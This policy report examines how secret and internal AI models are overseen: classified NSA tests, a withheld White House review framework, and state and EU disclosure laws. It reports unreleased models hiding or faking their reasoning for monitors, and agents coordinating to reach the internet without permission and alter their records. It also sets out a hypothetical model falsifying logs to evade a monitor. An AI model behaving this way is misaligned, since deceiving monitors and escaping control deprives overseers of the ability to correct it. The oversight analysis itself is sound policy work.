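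The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in its proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing. But a member who reveals secrets can lose a committee seat, and agencies may tell that member less afterward.

### The Mythos disclosure of June 2026

The public learned about one set of secret AI test results from Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. He said the head of the NSA had reported that Mythos broke into almost all classified systems. Twelve days later, an unnamed official confirmed to the Associated Press only that a model had identified vulnerabilities in such systems.

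The official's claim is weaker than Warner's, because a model can find a flaw by reading a program's code without being able to exploit it or reach any secret data. Warner described successful break-ins across most of the government. Both accounts could be accurate if, for example, the model found flaws in many systems and testers confirmed that an attacker could use them. Warner may also have simplified what he heard.

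Neither account gives enough detail to judge how worried people should be. That depends on how much access the testers gave the model at the start, whether anyone was defending the systems, and how quickly officials repaired the flaws. Warner's committee can ask the NSA about these details in private, but everyone else has only a senator's summary of what an official told him and a partial confirmation from an unnamed person.

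### What inspectors general and courts can find out

An inspector general can audit a secret AI programme without a whistleblower complaint, either as part of the office's annual plan or because Congress asks, and has a legal right to the agency's records. However, the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence can each stop an audit to protect national security, and must then explain the decision to Congress. An inspector general also has to know enough about a programme to choose it for an audit.

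Courts depend on someone bringing a case, and a person harmed by a secret model may never find out. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not show that the government was going to intercept their messages. A traveller whom a secret model had wrongly flagged as a danger would have trouble suing for the same reason. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves some spying in secret and usually hears only the government's side, might learn of a model if the model changed how an agency chose its targets or handled Americans' data.

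People can also ask for records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has any. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. Such a response is reasonable for some AI capabilities. If the NSA admitted to having records about a model that breaks a particular cipher, foreign governments would stop using the cipher, and if it denied having any, they would learn that the cipher was probably safe.

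A requester can defeat a Glomar response by showing that the government has officially acknowledged the secret. A leak or an anonymous confirmation is generally not enough. In 2013 an appeals court rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had records on drone strikes, because senior officials had publicly discussed the CIA's interest in the strikes.

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if there is a reasonable danger that disclosing it would harm national security. The head of the responsible department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. In the leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilian engineers sued after a bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia in 1948. The air force refused to hand over its accident report, and the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without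 reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment.

If a drone with a secret AI pilot killed engineers, the government could refuse to give their families evidence about the drone, and it might also block testimony from the contractor's staff. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government block testimony from two former CIA contractors about a secret prison in Poland, although the prison's existence was already widely known. Judges can demand to see disputed evidence in private, but they rarely overrule officials on what would harm national security.

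### The double black box

Even an overseer with access to a secret programme may not be able to tell how its AI reaches its answers. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this problem the "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name. One box is the secrecy around national security work, and the other is the AI model. Deeks argues that together they make it much harder to ensure that agencies use AI lawfully and competently, and that officials can justify their decisions.

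Secrecy and the difficulty of understanding AI models each undermine the usual remedy for the other. Outsiders can't see a secret operation, so they rely on the officials inside to explain it to Congress or a judge. But an official who used a model to choose a target may not know why the model chose it. Hundreds of researchers can test a commercial model that nobody understands and compare results, but only a few cleared people can do this with a secret model, and they may all work for the agency that built it.

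The argument is convincing about who gets to inspect the models, but it may overstate how opaque they are. A tester can give a model ten thousand invented cases, change one detail at a time and record every answer, which nobody could do with a human analyst. The agency can also keep a complete log of the model's real decisions. An inspector with the right access and skills might learn more about a model's mistakes than about a person's. Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than opacity, because it determines whether anyone independent can run such tests.

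In 2023 Deeks suggested treating the riskiest national security uses of AI somewhat like covert action, with approval at the top of government and notice to Congress. This would help close the gap for upgrades if the law defined risk by what a model can do. Congress would also need technical staff with clearances, or its members would more often be briefed on programs they couldn't evaluate, as Rockefeller was.

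### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The government also keeps secret some of the rules it applies to private AI models. They come from section 3 of Executive Order 14409.

The first part deals with the classified benchmarks and the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The White House requires the NSA director to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency about that threshold. Because the threshold is secret, a developer can't work out on its own whether its model is covered.

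The second part calls for a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". It can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids. The public could wait longer than 30 days if the developer gives its partners time with the model first, although news reports often describe the 30 days as coming before public release.

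In the last part, the White House says it does not intend to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, but this disclaimer applies only to section 3 and does not limit the government's other powers. The Commerce Department relied on one of those powers, export control, in its June directive to Anthropic, so a company deciding whether to volunteer has good reason to consider them. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that disagreed with the NSA's judgement could not sue on the basis of the order.

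The Congressional Research Service noted that the voluntary system could miss a dangerous model if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. It also warned that government systems holding sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Many people expected to read the framework because the order does not require officials to classify it. But the official said that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

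The next day, officials explained the framework to invited companies. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) cited three sources who said only participants would get the details. *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reported that officials also told the companies about plans for a public event to promote the framework.

The framework would exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic uncertainties, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The question about sharing matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also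 tests advanced models.

### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent a request for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act to four agencies, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority behind it. It also covered GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse announced in July through which companies and agencies coordinate the repair of software flaws, and asked who was taking part, on what terms and under what authority.

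Such requests can take years. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reports an average wait of 1,011 days at US Central Command, which runs military operations in the Middle East, and about 564 days at the State Department. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the judge to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and produce the records by the end of the month, with a list justifying anything they withheld (Protect Democracy, 2026).

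The first release came quickly, but nearly all of its 132 pages from the White House science office were blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). They revealed little beyond the involvement of the office's director and another senior technology official. In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework, the trusted partners, the terms companies had received for joining GOLD EAGLE, and the legal authority for both programmes.

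The government gave its main answer in a letter of 30 October, withholding every record on its AI pre-release review framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the government did this despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The fullest account is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which describes the letter and its index of 30 records, 60 pages in total.

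| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015; privileged government communications |
| A draft of the executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 Act; confidential business information |

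The dates show that officials began approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The government also cited the draft order as its record on legal authority. It may need little authority to ask companies for help, but it would need a statute to compel them.

The national security exemption applies only to information that officials have properly classified, but the official said in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials might have classified it later. The 2009 executive order on classification allows this after a records request if the agency's head, deputy head or senior security official takes part in or directs the decision. Or the official might have been wrong in August. If the framework was already classified when officials explained it to companies, everyone present would have needed a clearance.

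According to Bot Mutiny, the letter claims that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". This phrase does not match the wording for any of the three classification levels, so readers cannot tell from it which level the government means.

The other grounds seem stronger for some records than for others. The government derived the partner names from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence, and businesses usually treat such lists as private. The 2015 Act protects cyber threat information that companies share with the government, and a framework the government wrote itself does not obviously fit that description. The exemption for privileged communications mainly protects drafts and internal advice, but the government also relies on the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents. The judge could read the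 seven pages in private and decide whether any part is safe to release. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's claims by 6 November.

### Whether the framework should stay secret

The White House gave Semafor no reason for keeping the framework private, so the arguments for secrecy come mostly from the October letter and outside commentators. One commentator in Semafor argued that the review's real purpose is to give the government a head start on models' offensive and defensive cyber abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. Publishing the test questions would also let a developer train its model to do badly on them and avoid review. Spies could use a list of trusted partners to choose which companies to hack. Officials may also want to change an experimental process quickly, without a public argument over each revision.

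These are good reasons to withhold the benchmarks, results and partner names, but much weaker reasons to hide how a company enters the process, who decides and how long a decision takes. The same commentator pointed out that governments do not use secret methods to approve drugs or test cars. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* makes a similar comparison with banks, whose outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation.

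Unpublished rules also make oversight harder for Congress, the courts and independent researchers. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress cannot properly oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify". OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed reports on the Hugging Face incident within about six weeks, but safety researchers still can't tell whether the government's review checks for the kind of behaviour involved in that incident.

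Another objection is that secrecy helps the largest companies, which have read rules that their competitors have not. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported in September that more than two dozen groups from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that officials mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the August briefings. Firms may also not volunteer if they don't know what they would be agreeing to, which would defeat the framework's purpose.

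If the framework covers only the most advanced American models, as Dahlkamp and colleagues suggest, most small developers will never need a review. The disadvantage is more serious for a start-up near the secret threshold that has to plan its release, or a security company that wants to become a trusted partner but doesn't know how to apply. The order lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, but this is less useful to a company that hasn't seen the terms of the review.

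### A public summary and cleared reviewers

The simplest improvement would be a public version of the framework. It could explain how developers apply, what officials may do with a model, who can see the results, how the government chooses trusted partners and how a company can dispute a decision. The government could also publish yearly figures, such as how many models it reviewed and how long the reviews took. Protect Democracy wants the names of participants but has said it does not want the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The names are harder to release safely, but the government could publish the selection criteria and let the inspectors general check whether officials followed them.

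Officials could also describe the threshold publicly while keeping the exact score and the test questions classified. For example, they could say that a model is likely to be covered if it can find and exploit new flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Developers would then know roughly when to contact them.

A summary would not show whether the NSA's tests are good, but outside experts with clearances could check them. There is a similar arrangement at the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress told in 2015 to keep a list of cleared outsiders who can advise it on privacy or technology in important cases. A panel of cleared computer scientists could examine the NSA's benchmarks, run some of its own tests, and send a full report to the intelligence committees, with an outline made public.

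The reviewers would need protection from the officials they review. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency whose members have clearances, wrote the report that Wyden and Heinrich wanted declassified. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it with too few members to do much of its formal work. If Congress hired the scientists itself, the president could not remove them, but they would still depend on the NSA for access to its tests.

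## What companies must reveal about AI models they keep internal

A company can keep a powerful AI model secret by not releasing it, without a classification order or government approval. Its legal duties to tell anyone about the model depend mainly on how much computing power was used to train it, how much money the company makes, and whether outsiders can use the model.

### What outsiders know about internal models

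Some of what the public knows about internal models comes from the companies themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Staff used it heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data. It seemed to be stronger than Mythos 5, but Anthropic had no plans to release it and described it as one of many exploratory versions. The company was also less confident than before in its risk assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Without tests that can measure those improvements, a company can't fully report what its model can do, even if it wants to.

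In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources on internal debates at the two companies. The sources said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models were hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

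OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It had already delayed training one recent model to improve security. Neither company disputed that stronger models exist, and some of those models' results are public. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The claims about control are harder to check because outsiders have not seen most of the tests.

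In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart by METR to try to measure the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models. Between late February and late September 2026, the best model available to most of the company's staff was on average about five points ahead of its best public model on a capability index. This confirms a steady gap, but a legislator or a hospital cannot learn from a few index points what the internal model could do that the public one could not.

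### Internal use without safeguards

Internal models may also run with fewer protections than public ones. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, raised this at a September briefing, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026). Chan said that models inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that the tests companies publish might not represent how they use their models.

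OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test in which its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude models hacked three companies during tests while running without the monitoring it uses on public versions. Testers can have a good reason to turn off safeguards, since they learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. But they then need much stronger barriers around the test. These cases do not show how often staff use unprotected models for everyday work.

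Chan and Manning had just published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist, an Anthropic co-founder and others about a different danger, that AI could soon automate AI research itself. If better models produce still better models, progress could speed up sharply. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August.

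Whether AI progress accelerates once AI does all the research depends partly on *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1, because new ideas get harder to find. Estimates of *r* from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about 18 months. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and that a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent this. The possibility still matters for disclosure law because the models doing the research would be internal, and most laws require companies to report when they release a model.

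### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which also contains the whistleblower protections for AI safety staff, is the clearest example of a law that covers internal models. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These duties apply once a company has begun to train such a model, even if it never releases the model.

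The public learns about a company's general approach to risk, but not about the individual models it keeps internal. Each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The company must report on a specific model only when it deploys that model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving a third party access mainly to evaluate the model does not count as deployment.

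Large developers must tell the state somewhat more. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. The Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* offers a confidential channel for these summaries.

Few people will read the internal-use summaries, because the office may show them only to staff with a specific need to know, and nobody can obtain them through a public records request. The law lets officials forward incident reports and employees' warnings to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. Amendments in September 2025 removed the internal-use assessments from public disclosure, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators reasonably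 feared exposing weaknesses to attackers, but they could have required a short annual account that names no companies, as the law does for incidents from 2027.

The summaries may also contain little detail, because the law does not list what they must include, such as test scores, the share of research the model does, or how many copies are running. Three months is also a long time between summaries if research speeds up. In the scenario Chan and colleagues describe, one reporting period could contain two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

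Developers must separately report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These duties cover internal use, but the definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control or the theft of weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

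The Hugging Face break-in is a useful test of that definition. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were meant to work separately, coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and tried to alter their own records. Nobody was physically hurt, so most of the definition's categories would not apply. The attempt to alter the records might fit the deception category, since the test was meant to measure hacking ability and not dishonesty. OpenAI would then have had to decide whether the event showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and a company has reason to make that kind of judgement in its own favour.

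A company may stay silent about an internal model, but it may not make materially false or misleading statements about the model's catastrophic risks, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, although a public lawsuit might hurt it more.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, defends the general approach. It argues that companies hold most of the expertise, so the state should let them design their own safety practices while it checks their claims and gathers evidence for later laws. But it accepts that California still needs better evaluation, fuller incident reporting and a response to AI that automates AI research. The state has limited means of checking claims about internal models,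 because SB 53 gives it no general right to test a model or inspect the full assessment behind a summary.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally went further than California's SB 53 and would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace much of it with text modelled on SB 53. The amended law uses SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

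New York will require companies to publish a safety framework and to report safety incidents to a new office in its Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Because the two states' laws are so similar, a company will probably send New York much the same confidential summaries of internal risk that it sends California. As in California, the public will see the framework, but will see a report on each model only after its release. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

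### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the EU threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also assess the model's risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

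However, these duties apply only to companies that place a model on the EU market. An explanatory passage in the Act indicates that a company's own model does not count as being on the market if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. A company that uses a model only in its own laboratory therefore has a good argument that it has no duties to the Commission.

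If an internal model writes the training data for a chatbot sold in Europe, the Commission could argue that the model is essential to that product. The Commission's guidelines also treat everything a company builds from one large initial training run as a single model, so an internal version that shares its initial training with a public model might share its legal duties too. Both arguments would be weak for a model that the company trained from scratch and used only to test research ideas.

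The voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model, normally by the time they release it. They agree to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious security breach such as a model copying its own weights elsewhere. The public might see summaries of the framework and model report, but only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

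Chan and colleagues conclude that current mandatory reporting rules either inadequately cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators companies must report. They cite the laws in California and New York and the EU code. The first criticism fits the EU code best, and the second fits California's law.

### Federal law and pre-emption

No general federal law requires a company to disclose an internal model. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The deadline for the voluntary government review under Executive Order 14409 depends on when a developer shares a model with trusted partners, so a developer that never shares a model has no deadline. A publicly traded company must tell investors about material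 risks, but it can often do so in general terms.

Federal law could also override, or pre-empt, the state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where this happens. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for legislation to replace them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration would need an Act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation.

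California was still building on its law in November 2026. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for independent checks during training and development as well as deployment. The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Companies do not have to follow these proposals yet.

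### Apollo's proposals and later ones

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, set out an early plan for governing internal models in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Its two main fears were that a model secretly pursuing its own goals might sabotage the research it was helping with, and that a company might gain enormous power before anyone outside noticed. The table compares the plan's main proposals with the rules in late 2026.

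| Apollo's proposal | Adopted? |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks that cover internal use and include ways to detect and control a scheming model | Partly. California requires frameworks to cover internal use, but companies choose the tests and controls. |
| Rules on which people and AI systems may use an internal model, and for what | Not as a specific legal duty. Companies set their own rules. |
| Internal bodies to oversee how staff use the model | Partly. California requires "internal governance practices", but no separate board. |
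| Disclosure to selected outsiders, such as governments | Yes in California, through confidential summaries. |
| Emergency plans agreed with governments | Mostly no. Companies must report incidents, but need not plan for them jointly. |

Chan and colleagues would add standard measurements, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces and the speed of improvement. They also suggest that independent reviewers could evaluate models before internal use, or work inside the companies as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power stations. This would correct the main weakness of a written summary, which is that readers can't tell what the company left out.

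Others want to limit internal use directly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a new model to develop a more capable one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) would require the company to offer the model to the public during that time. He argues that a company has less and less reason to do so voluntarily. Preparing a model for release takes work that could go into research, and the company may expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models.

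Patel also argues that before a company lets a model build its successor, it must solve all the problems it would have to solve for a public release, and others besides. This is persuasive for a model that deceives its monitors, since such a model has its best opportunity to do damage inside a research laboratory. It is less persuasive for misuse, because a model that would help a determined stranger make a biological weapon might be acceptable if only 50 vetted researchers could use it. Forcing its release could then create a danger that internal use did not.

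### Example: six months with a secret research model

Suppose a large company in California trains a model from scratch that is far stronger than anything it sells. On 1 February 2027, it starts using the model for research only, with no plans to release it. The company sells weaker models in Europe and has signed the EU code. On 10 March, staff discover that the model has falsified its activity logs to hide forbidden experiments from a monitor.

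| Date | California | EU | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February: research begins | Follow the published framework; no notice about this model | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| 10 March: staff find the false logs | Report by 25 March if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe | Probably nothing, unless the model counts as being on the market | Nothing |
| 1 May: three months | Confidential summary of any assessment of internal risk | Probably nothing | Nothing |
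| 1 August: six months | Second summary | Probably nothing | Nothing |

New York would probably also expect a report about the false logs within 72 hours. The company could voluntarily tell any of these governments more, and it might have to update its published framework if it changed its safety practices. But by August it could have obeyed every rule without telling the public that the model exists. A few officials in California would know something about its risks, though perhaps not how much stronger it is than the public models.

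This would change quickly if the company decided to release the model. If it chose in July to sell the model in Europe that autumn, it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks and send the AI Office a report on the model. California would also require it to publish a report by the day of release.

Suppose that in May the NSA hires the company under a classified contract to adapt the model for breaking into foreign networks. Officials could classify the adapted version and its test results, but not the original model or the company's own research, so the company would still have to give California its summaries about those.

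The company could not describe the NSA's version in those summaries, because the state officials who read them would have to hold clearances and have a federal need to know. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The EU Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The NSA's inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees would instead oversee the adapted version, if the agency judged the work significant enough to report.

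The false logs from March would be the hardest to track. The NSA's adapted version might have the same fault, but California's officials would know only about the original model, and the intelligence committees might know only about the NSA's version. SB 53 lets California forward the incident report to the federal government but does not require it. The company's own engineers might be the only people who knew about both versions, and any who worked on the contract would need to be careful about what they told colleagues outside it.
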